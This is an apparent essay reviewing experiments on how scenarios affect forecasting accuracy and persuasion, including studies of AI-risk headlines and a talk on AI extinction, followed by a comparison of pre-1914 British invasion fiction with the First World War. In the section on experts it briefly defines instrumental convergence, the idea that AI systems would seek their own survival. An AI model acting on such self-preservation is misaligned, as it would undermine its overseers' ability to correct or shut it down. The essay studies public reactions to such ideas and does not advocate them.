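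Tetlock later helped run an experiment that favoured scenarios, at least when they came with some instruction. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament in which five university-based teams competed. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into its entry (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

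Scenario training taught people to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change, and to check that their probabilities for a complete set of competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes (groups of similar past cases), average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

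The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The team graded them with Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. Both differences were statistically significant. The average scores for people working alone and for people working in teams were as follows (lower is better):

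| Forecasters and training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training seems to have come in the first week of a question. By the middle of a question, the forecasters with scenario training were no better than those with none, and in the last week the teams with scenario training were slightly worse. Imagining several futures plausibly helps most when there is little news to go on, but these gaps are small and the pattern could be partly chance. Probability training helped in all three periods. The project dropped scenario training in the second year.

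The gap between the two kinds of training may also be smaller than the first year suggested. In 2016, Chang and colleagues analysed four years of the project. According to Collins's summary in *Better forecasting*, they found that training improved accuracy every year, by around 10 percent for either kind. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock gave the same figure for about an hour of training, but thought practice at forecasting mattered more in the long run. The choice of forecasters also mattered more than training. In the second year, the project put its top 2 percent of forecasters into teams together, and they scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last.

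The most likely reason scenarios helped these forecasters, after hurting Tetlock's experts, is that the training covered the errors the experts had made. In the version that Chang and colleagues studied, the first step was to make the probabilities add up properly, and later steps included challenging assumptions and considering the best and worst cases. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and the forecasters knew they would be scored.

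The experiment can't show which part of the training worked. Imagining new futures may have improved the forecasts, or the warnings alone may have done so. The forecasters learned to produce several short scenarios of their own about questions that would soon have answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reading someone else's long, vivid story, which is how most people encounter an AI scenario.

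### Coherent stories about refugees

People who write scenarios can also make forecasts without being asked to. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, describes an experiment from December 2015 in which 40 students in Turkey received a short lesson in brainstorming. The students then imagined that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and wrote 135 scenarios for the following six months. Counting only each student's first scenario, they made 176 forecasts, about 44 percent of which came true within six months.

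It is hard to know whether that is good, because Wicke and colleagues had no comparison group that made forecasts without writing scenarios, and the forecasts had no probabilities attached. Almost four in five forecasts were general rather than specific. One student wrote that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", which would be hard to get wrong. But the researchers counted a forecast as false if they couldn't find evidence for it in a reliable source, so the true share of correct forecasts may be higher.

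The researchers rated 98.5 percent of the students' scenarios highly for coherence, meaning that their ideas didn't contradict one another, but more than half of the forecasts they checked failed. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate on average.

### What planners do with scenarios

Researchers have also tested whether scenarios change planners' recommendations about what to build or buy. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops at three American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics. At two of the agencies, each expert judged a list of projects, worked through one randomly assigned scenario in a group and judged the projects again. After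 lunch, the experts saw all the scenarios and judged the projects a third time.

After considering a single scenario, experts tended to shift their judgements towards projects that suited it. At one agency, an ocean port, experts changed 71 percent of their judgements. Among the changed judgements about projects that looked useful in the expert's scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. Projects that looked wasteful in the scenario lost support in a similar way. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgements about half as often as the average.

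Seeing several scenarios did not make the experts less confident. At the port, 69 percent of their judgements differed from those they had given before the workshop, but their average confidence stayed about the same (81.1 percent before, 81.4 percent after). Experts at the third agency did favour flexibility more after seeing several scenarios. They could recommend anything from building specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure and deciding later, and support for the least flexible choice fell from 65 to 50 percent.

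No control group spent the day discussing transport without scenarios, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Nobody can say yet whether the new recommendations were better, because the investments were for the next 30 years. A preference for flexibility does at least make sense when the future is uncertain, provided that the drawbacks of waiting aren't too great.

Planners can also ignore a frightening scenario they have read. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to describe how they would finish a real assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic case. The worst cases contained about six problems each, such as a computer crash that destroys all the data, while the realistic cases contained about one for every two students.

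The students then predicted when they would finish. Those who had described six worst-case scenarios were no more cautious than the others. They rated these scenarios 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 8.6 for the realistic ones, and apparently disregarded them. No student expected to miss the deadline, but 20 percent did. Believing the worst-case scenarios wouldn't have made the predictions more accurate, because the finish times in those scenarios were too late by about as much as the predictions were too early.

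In a later experiment in the series, making a gloomy scenario more believable didn't help either. But people did take such scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone else would take. This may explain why the forecasters in Istanbul accepted a grim story about Poland while students dismissed one about their homework. If organisations behave like students, an AI company may dismiss a story about its own safety tests failing, while a regulator takes it seriously. Governments have ignored gloomy scenarios before, though. Wicke and colleagues mention that American intelligence agencies had considered some aspects of the Arab Spring in a worst-case scenario, but decision-makers paid no attention.

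Sometimes a planner only wants to avoid being unprepared for an extreme outcome. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether a change of wording could help. They asked 264 people for high and low values of British house prices and COVID-19 deaths some months ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, which started at about £264,000, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £100,000 with "probable" and "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 with "surprising", depending on the version of the task.

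The two versions showed different numbers of causes and connections, but this had no significant effect on the width of the ranges. The word "surprising" widened the ranges more than a complicated causal diagram did. Wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate. A planner who forecast that house prices would be between zero and a billion pounds would never be surprised, but nobody could use that forecast to plan.

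### Choosing a better exercise

Using several scenarios instead of one keeps a planner from preparing for only one future, but it does not reliably improve forecasts. Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that thinking about alternative scenarios had raised accuracy in one, lowered it in another and made no difference in two more. A second scenario can also move people's forecasts too far from the first, an effect that some researchers call scenario dilution.

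Who writes the scenarios may matter as much as how many there are. In the experiments that Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed, people who wrote their own alternatives became less confident in their predictions, while people who received alternatives from a researcher became more confident. The experiments were few and differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the suspicion that writing a scenario exposes gaps that readers don't notice. Writing scenarios doesn't necessarily keep forecasters from being misled, since Tetlock's experts imagined their own.

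Making those experts' probabilities add up to 100 percent after the exercise can leave their forecasts worse than before it. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 75 percent chance of staying together. After the exercise she gives it 60 percent, and gives three kinds of break-up 40, 33 and 25 percent, for a total of 158. An organiser could divide everything by 1.58 to bring the total to 100. But Canada's chance of staying together would then be only 38 percent, about half her original estimate, although she has learned no new facts about Canada. If Canada stays together, her Brier score on that question worsens from 0.13 to 0.77.

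Keeping the total at 100 throughout is probably better. An expert who wants to give Alberta's departure another five points then has to take them from some other outcome and say why. This makes her compare the stories with each other, which Tetlock's experts found hard.

As Collins describes it, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project began with the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general, and only then looked at the particular case. They also paid attention to deadlines, while ordinary forecasters gave much the same probability to an event within six months as to the same event within twelve. Both habits would help people judge scenarios, the second when a scenario includes dates.

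Base rates and scenarios can work together. In an earlier experiment that Newby-Clark and colleagues discuss, students first said when they would finish a task if they finished at their typical time, and then wrote a scenario, drawn from past experience, in which this happened. Their predictions became somewhat less optimistic, whereas simply imagining the worst had no effect. Because the students used both their record and a scenario, either may have caused the change. Still, starting with the base rate is sensible. Suppose 5 out of 100 similar separatist movements have broken up a country within ten years. A forecaster who starts with a gripping story about Quebec may estimate a 30 percent chance without considering the other 99 movements, while one who starts at 5 percent needs a good reason to go that high.

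AI takeovers have no such record, which makes it much harder to start from a base rate. But many steps in an AI scenario do have precedents. Before reading how those steps turn out in the scenario, a forecaster can look up how long companies have kept a technical lead or how often rival governments have agreed on arms limits within a year.

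## Experiments on people who read or watch catastrophe stories

Most people who read or watch a catastrophe story aren't forecasters, and nobody asks them for a probability afterwards. Campaigners who write such stories usually assume that a vivid account will change more minds than a dry one. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than forty years, and the early results were disappointing.

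In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect of vividness on persuasion to be "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote that conclusion but partly contradict it. They pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that compared a more vivid message with a duller one. On average, the vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more. An effect of that size means the average reader of the vivid message is more persuaded than about 62 percent of those who read the dull one. The effect on what people intended to do was slightly larger, at 0.39.

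These averages are probably a little too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the figures. Many participants were students, and the messages they saw were very different from stories about the end of civilisation. A typical vivid message had a photograph where the dull one had a scientific diagram.

Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which readers found vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes more than the dull ones did. So writers who judge a scenario by how powerful readers say it is may overestimate how many minds it changed.

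### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about how a nuclear attack on the United States affects ordinary people in the Midwest. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the arms race, organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared that it would, and one magazine publisher predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, but the hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

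Researchers telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film didn't transform views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was that support rose for President Reagan, whose policies many people had expected the film to undermine. This was possibly because his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and told viewers that preventing such a war was the whole point of American policy.

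In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed the many other studies of the film. She cites 14 papers that found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. Researchers used samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and questioned people minutes to months after the broadcast. But 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined it, so there wasn't much room for support to grow. The film also didn't discuss what the government should do.

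People did think about nuclear war more after the broadcast, and they were more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival. Some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The extra attention faded after several weeks. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so Fiske attributes much of the effect to the publicity.

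Fiske found that *The Day After*, a film that showed a nuclear war in detail, had essentially no effect on how likely people thought such a war was. Carroll's experiment might have suggested otherwise, since students in it thought a Carter victory more likely after merely imagining one. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and did find changes in people's estimates of the probability of war. People also felt less able to do anything to prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to try.

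Many of these changes occurred in the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the controversy around the film contributed. This is plausible, but other news might have contributed too. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. A survey taken before and after a film can't separate the film's effect from the effects of other events in between. The film also didn't start the public's fear of nuclear war. According to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

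Viewers could also understand the film's message without changing their opinions. An American news programme interviewed two politically active families on opposite sides of the disarmament debate. According to Overpeck, both saw the film as an argument against nuclear deterrence. The family that supported deterrence called it propaganda, while the family that wanted a freeze welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people.

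### Headlines and articles about AI doom

Another worry is that warnings about extinction will distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic threats from AI, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

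The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, this concern rose slightly, by 0.18 points on the same scale. In the second, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Even after reading these headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

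This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a regulator with a fixed budget can't spend more on both dangers the way a person can worry more about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

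Longer texts can change some opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition in which people read excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. The 97 people in the final sample answered questions before and after reading. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but the evidence for that change was weaker, with a ratio of about 37.

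The readers didn't become noticeably more inclined to blame developers when AI causes harm, or to expect AI to replace human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is probably the most relevant question for takeover stories. The questions about control and safety testing were also different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing. The result on AI's overall effect on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

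The main part of the experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read fairly neutral articles about AI, some of which described software as if it thought and made decisions, while others avoided such language. The difference had little or no effect on readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content may matter more than its style. If so, AI scenarios may owe less of their influence to thriller technique than Marcus fears, though describing software as if it thinks is only one part of that technique.

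### Experts and a self-selected audience

AI experts may be harder to move than the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. The survey software randomly assigned each of them one of four readings:

- a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher;
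- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies;
- a passage from "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid AI progress, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future;
- an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, as a baseline.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid passage had about the same effect as the magazine article. The experts rated Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that one of the readings had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

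Field suggests that the experts have robust worldviews that a short text can't easily shift. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A simple comparison between two groups of 22 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and the average effect of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's analysis was 0.31. Asking the same people before and after the reading makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

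A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He based the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

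The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used each range's midpoint, so the median's move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a 20-point rise. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

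How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.) The bottom row deserves little weight, since 20 percent of ten experts is two people.

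The audience wasn't typical of the public, because everyone in it had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Their average estimate before the talk was already about three times the 16 percent that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask people to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96 percent did. These results don't show how a less interested audience would have reacted.

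The study also had no control group. If similar people had answered the survey twice with an unrelated talk in between, the researchers could have subtracted any change that comes from simply answering again. Even then, some people might have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The survey's anonymity reduces that risk, but the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results, and he has spent years trying to convince people of the view that gained ground. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but somebody with less at stake should repeat the study with a control group.

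### Stories about the reader's own life

The most careful of these experiments were about science funding and satellites. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own future. The program writes the opening using participants' answers to questions about their lives. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the program suggests phrases when they pause. In the first experiment, they wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

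The researchers randomly assigned about 1,900 people to write one of these stories, to read a ready-made story about the same issue, or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They then measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and how strongly they supported policies to deal with it. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story over each alternative, in standard deviations:

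| Experiment and comparison | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, against a ready-made story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they had a large effect on policy attitudes only for satellites. A frightening story can therefore make a danger feel personal without much changing what people want the government to do, as *The Day After* did.

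The groups that read the ready-made stories are the best guide to how an AI scenario affects its readers, and the table allows a rough estimate of that effect. In the satellite experiment, the personalised story scored 0.67 higher than unrelated writing and 0.54 higher than the ready-made story, which puts the ready-made story only about 0.13 above unrelated writing. For science funding, the same subtraction gives slightly less than zero. Both differences could be due to chance. Yet the ready-made stories made the risks feel closer by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The satellite story is the better comparison for a catastrophe scenario because it came from a NATO workshop and described the consequences of an attack, while the science story was about a girl whose cancer was cured.

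Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding were harder to change because people had already made up their minds. In the previous two years, science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity, and people's opinions about it were more closely tied to their politics. This explanation is reasonable, but some of the gap may come from the second experiment's better questions about attitudes. The first experiment used only two questions, one of which was about how much American science had benefited the participant. The second used seven, including questions about spending and voting.

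Participants' comments show that detail can make a scenario less effective as well as more. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the story working and for it failing. It helped some of them imagine the consequences of the cuts, but others didn't believe it. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy.

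### Newcomers and people who already know the subject

In both the Harvard study and the science-funding experiment, the people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. Among participants unfamiliar with science funding, the personalised story improved policy attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made one, while the effect among the rest was close to zero. The satellite experiment found a weaker form of the same pattern. According to Fiske, the young and the politically inexperienced were also especially likely to say they had learned a lot from *The Day After*.

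Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because they had more to learn, or because they knew fewer objections and so were more easily convinced by a bad argument. Both explanations predict the same pattern. At Harvard, people with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates before the talk, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which could mean that they learned something or that they spent an hour hearing mostly one side's case.

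Field's experts don't clearly fit this pattern. They knew a lot about machine learning, but 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.) Many of these experts were new to arguments about AI takeover, yet the readings didn't reliably change their views. Perhaps knowing how the technology works gave them reasons to reject the arguments, or perhaps the sample was too small to show an effect. The experts in Field's survey who were more familiar with ideas from AI safety tended to be more worried, so knowing the arguments doesn't necessarily make people sceptical.

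If familiarity does protect people from being swayed, scenarios about AI should gradually become less persuasive. AI is constantly in the news, so it is probably closer in familiarity to science funding than to satellite cybersecurity. A new scenario would then mostly affect people who have not yet formed an opinion, and those could include politicians newly responsible for the subject.

### Lasting effects, officials and the truth

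Almost all the experiments on AI and on personalised stories measured opinions within minutes of the reading, the talk or the writing. The effects may fade, as the extra attention to nuclear war did in 1983, but they can also grow. In *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, people read warnings about becoming a problem drinker and answered questions again 48 hours later. By then, the emotionally interesting information had become more influential and the duller information less so. Two days is still short compared with the years it takes to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

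None of these researchers tested how officials react to catastrophe stories. Government planners took part in the transport workshops, but they were choosing between investments. Officials have advisers, hear from people who disagree, and have to give up something else to pay for whatever they support, so they may be harder to persuade than volunteers in an online survey. But persuading one official can matter more than persuading a million viewers, and a national survey would not detect a change of mind in a single viewer, even a president such as Ronald Reagan, who wrote that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed".

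The experiments also didn't test whether people moved closer to the truth. Viewers who became more pessimistic about shelters and medical care after *The Day After* were probably better informed than before, since a Pentagon official had recently claimed that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. We can't make a similar judgment about the Harvard audience's estimates. Its newcomers and self-described experts started from similar averages and moved in opposite directions, so the two groups can't both have become more accurate on average, unless the small shift among the experts was noise.

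Researchers could test directly whether vivid scenarios make forecasts more accurate by using scenarios about events in the next few months. They could write two equally vivid versions with different predictions, randomly assign people to read one version or neither, and ask everyone for the probabilities of the events. Once the outcomes were known, they could compare the accuracy of each group of readers with that of the people who read neither. If each group simply moved towards its own version's predictions, vivid stories would be about as good at spreading mistakes as at correcting them.

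## Invasion stories compared with the war of 1914–1918

The British published stories about the next great war for 43 years before it began in 1914. Seven of these stories are specific enough to grade for accuracy against the actual war.

In Chesney's "The Battle of Dorking" (1871), an old man tells his grandchildren how Britain lost a war fifty years earlier. Germany annexes Holland and Denmark, and Britain declares war. A secret weapon destroys the warships that haven't gone overseas, the Germans land in Sussex, and poorly organised volunteers lose the decisive battle in the hills south of London.

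In William Le Queux's *The Great War in England in 1897* (1894), France and Russia attack and Germany takes the British side. In his *The Invasion of 1910* (1906), the Germans land in East Anglia without warning and capture London. According to a popular anecdote, the *Daily Mail* sent the invaders through towns where it hoped to sell more papers, but Melby traces the story to a 1951 memoir that gives no source. In Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two Englishmen in a small yacht discover that Germany is rehearsing a plan to invade by towing barges full of soldiers across the North Sea.

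H. G. Wells was more interested in weapons. In "The Land Ironclads" (1903), two armies face each other in trenches until one sends in huge armoured machines that crawl over the trenches and win in a day. In *The War in the Air* (1908), German airships cross the Atlantic and bomb New York. Other powers launch their own air fleets, and because aircraft can wreck a city but can't hold it, the fighting spreads until civilisation collapses.

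Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!" in the *Strand Magazine* in July 1914 and reprinted it in *Danger! and Other Stories* (1918). In the story, a small country called Norland defeats Britain by using eight submarines to sink the ships that bring Britain its food.

| Point | In the stories | In the war | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Germany in Chesney, Childers and *The Invasion of 1910*; France and Russia in Le Queux's earlier book | Germany, with France and Russia on Britain's side | Mostly right |
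| How war begins | Surprise attack in Le Queux; German seizure of small neighbours in Chesney; a colonial quarrel in "Danger!" | A Balkan assassination, five weeks of crisis, then a German invasion of Belgium | Mostly wrong, Chesney closest |
| Landing in Britain | Chesney and both Le Queux books; planned in Childers | None, though German ships shelled coastal towns | Wrong |
| Length | Usually days to months | Four years and three months | Wrong |
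| Trench deadlock | "The Land Ironclads" only | In the west from late 1914 until 1918 | Wells right |
| Machine guns and artillery | Shells wreck towns, but armies still advance quickly | Both weapons stopped most advances | Mostly wrong |
| Submarines and food | "Danger!" only | A serious threat in 1917, which Britain survived | Right danger, wrong outcome |
| Aircraft | Air fleets destroy civilisation in Wells | Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain | Right weapon, effect exaggerated |
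| Spies | A large network in Le Queux | Police arrested about twenty suspected agents when war began | Wrong |

(On spies, Le Queux gave an actual number. The introduction to *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), which he described as fact presented in the form of fiction, has more than 5,000 German agents at work in Britain.)

The most famous stories described a real danger, war with Germany, but were wrong about how it would come about. I. F. Clarke concluded in *Voices Prophesying War*, his history of the genre, that nearly all its writers expected a short war fought much like the previous one. Lawrence Freedman's *The Future of War* (2017) finds a similar weakness in military planners, who kept hoping that a strong first blow would decide the war and thought too little about what would happen if it didn't.

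Novelists had an extra reason to make this mistake. A landing, a battle and an occupation are much easier to turn into a good serial than a front line that hardly moves for three years.

### The enemy in the news

The stories did best at predicting who the enemy would be, but they deserve less credit for this than the table suggests. *Victorian and Edwardian Invasion Literature and Russia* (Linney, 2015) counts Britain's enemies in 135 works published between 1871 and 1914, some of which had more than one enemy.

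| Years | Russia | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1885 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 1886–1905 | 29 | 31 | 14 |
| 1906–1914 | 1 | 1 | 41 |

The changes follow British diplomacy closely. Eight of the early German stories appeared in the five years from 1871, just after Germany had beaten France. After France and Russia completed an alliance in 1894, stories in which they attacked Britain together became much more common. France almost disappeared as an enemy after its agreement with Britain in April 1904. Russia did the same after a similar agreement in 1907, though its defeat by Japan had already made it less frightening.

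Writers could also be quite casual about choosing Britain's enemy. In 1896 alone, according to Melby, Britain fought the United States in one story, the United States and France in another, and Russia and Turkey in a third, and fought France and Germany with American help in a fourth.

The 28 works of 1906–1910 that made Germany the enemy were not independent warnings, because their writers were reading the same newspapers. The newspapers may well have been right about Germany, which was building a large fleet close to Britain, but the stories added little to what newspaper readers already knew about which country to fear.

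The earlier stories that named France were no use as forecasts of 1914, but they weren't necessarily foolish. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, so naming France that year may have been sensible.

### Conan Doyle's submarines

"Danger!" is the strongest case for the genre, because it got the route right when most professionals hadn't.

Norland receives a British ultimatum over a colonial frontier, and its king is about to give in. A naval officer, Captain John Sirius, persuades him to leave the fleet in port and use the submarines only against merchant ships. The British quickly capture the port and destroy the fleet, and a London newspaper asks on its front page whether the war is over. Meanwhile the price of wheat rises from 35 shillings before the war to 52 after a few days, 84 after about two weeks and 100 by the middle of May.

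Britain imports four-fifths of its food, and the submarines cut the supply enough that the poor cannot afford what still arrives. Britain gives up after about five weeks, with more than 50,000 civilians dead.

Many of the story's details came true. Sirius torpedoes ships without warning and sinks neutral ones. Merchant captains zigzag to avoid him, and an armed liner sinks one of his submarines when it surfaces to use its gun.

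Conan Doyle worked out what submarines could do to an island that imported its food a few months before the Germans reached the same conclusion. He can't have been describing Germany's plans, because Germany doesn't seem to have had any. Hurd (1921), in *History of the Great War*, points out that the German navy had 28 completed submarines in the summer of 1914, far too few for a campaign against merchant ships. By his account, the Germans decided to attack merchant ships that autumn, after a single submarine had sunk three British cruisers.

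Some admirers give Conan Doyle too much credit. BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* calls Norland a thinly veiled Germany, but in the story the crew of a German liner cheer the submarine as they pass it, so Norland must be another country. Price (1996), in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, tried to locate Norland from the submarine's speed and course, but the calculation gave a position in the middle of the North Sea.

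#### What the admirals said

The *Strand* printed replies from naval experts alongside the story, and the Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) reprinted eight of them. The replies were more mixed than the usual account, in which the admirals scoffed and Conan Doyle was right. Frank Bullen, a writer of sea stories, thought the attack "eminently probable". Admiral Sir William Kennedy rightly didn't believe that so few submarines could destroy Britain's whole import trade, but thought they might do a lot of damage first. Admiral W. H. Henderson said, also rightly, that even part of the destruction would take many more boats.

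The experts were much worse at predicting what an enemy would be willing to do. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald didn't think any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. Henderson thought that no nation would permit the sinking of neutral vessels and that the officers responsible could be shot. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and on 7 May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people.

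Even on this point, the admirals were partly right. Henderson predicted that such attacks would "only recoil on the heads of the perpetrators", according to the BBC. American protests made Germany restrict its submarines in 1915 and again in 1916. When Germany lifted the restrictions in 1917, the United States entered the war.

Hurd goes too far in saying that hardly any naval officer of any country had seriously considered such attacks before the war. Lord Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, had considered them. A minister later confirmed that Fisher wrote a memorandum early in 1914 and that the prime minister and Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, received it personally (Hansard, 1918). The MPs who asked about it said it had warned of the danger to merchant shipping. Churchill told Fisher that no civilised power would do such a thing, much as Penrose Fitzgerald told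 Conan Doyle.

#### The losses of 1917

The war most closely resembled "Danger!" in the spring of 1917. 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016) describes German naval leaders' own forecast that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of British shipping a month for six months, Britain would have to surrender before American soldiers could make a difference. The campaign began on 1 February with 105 operational submarines.

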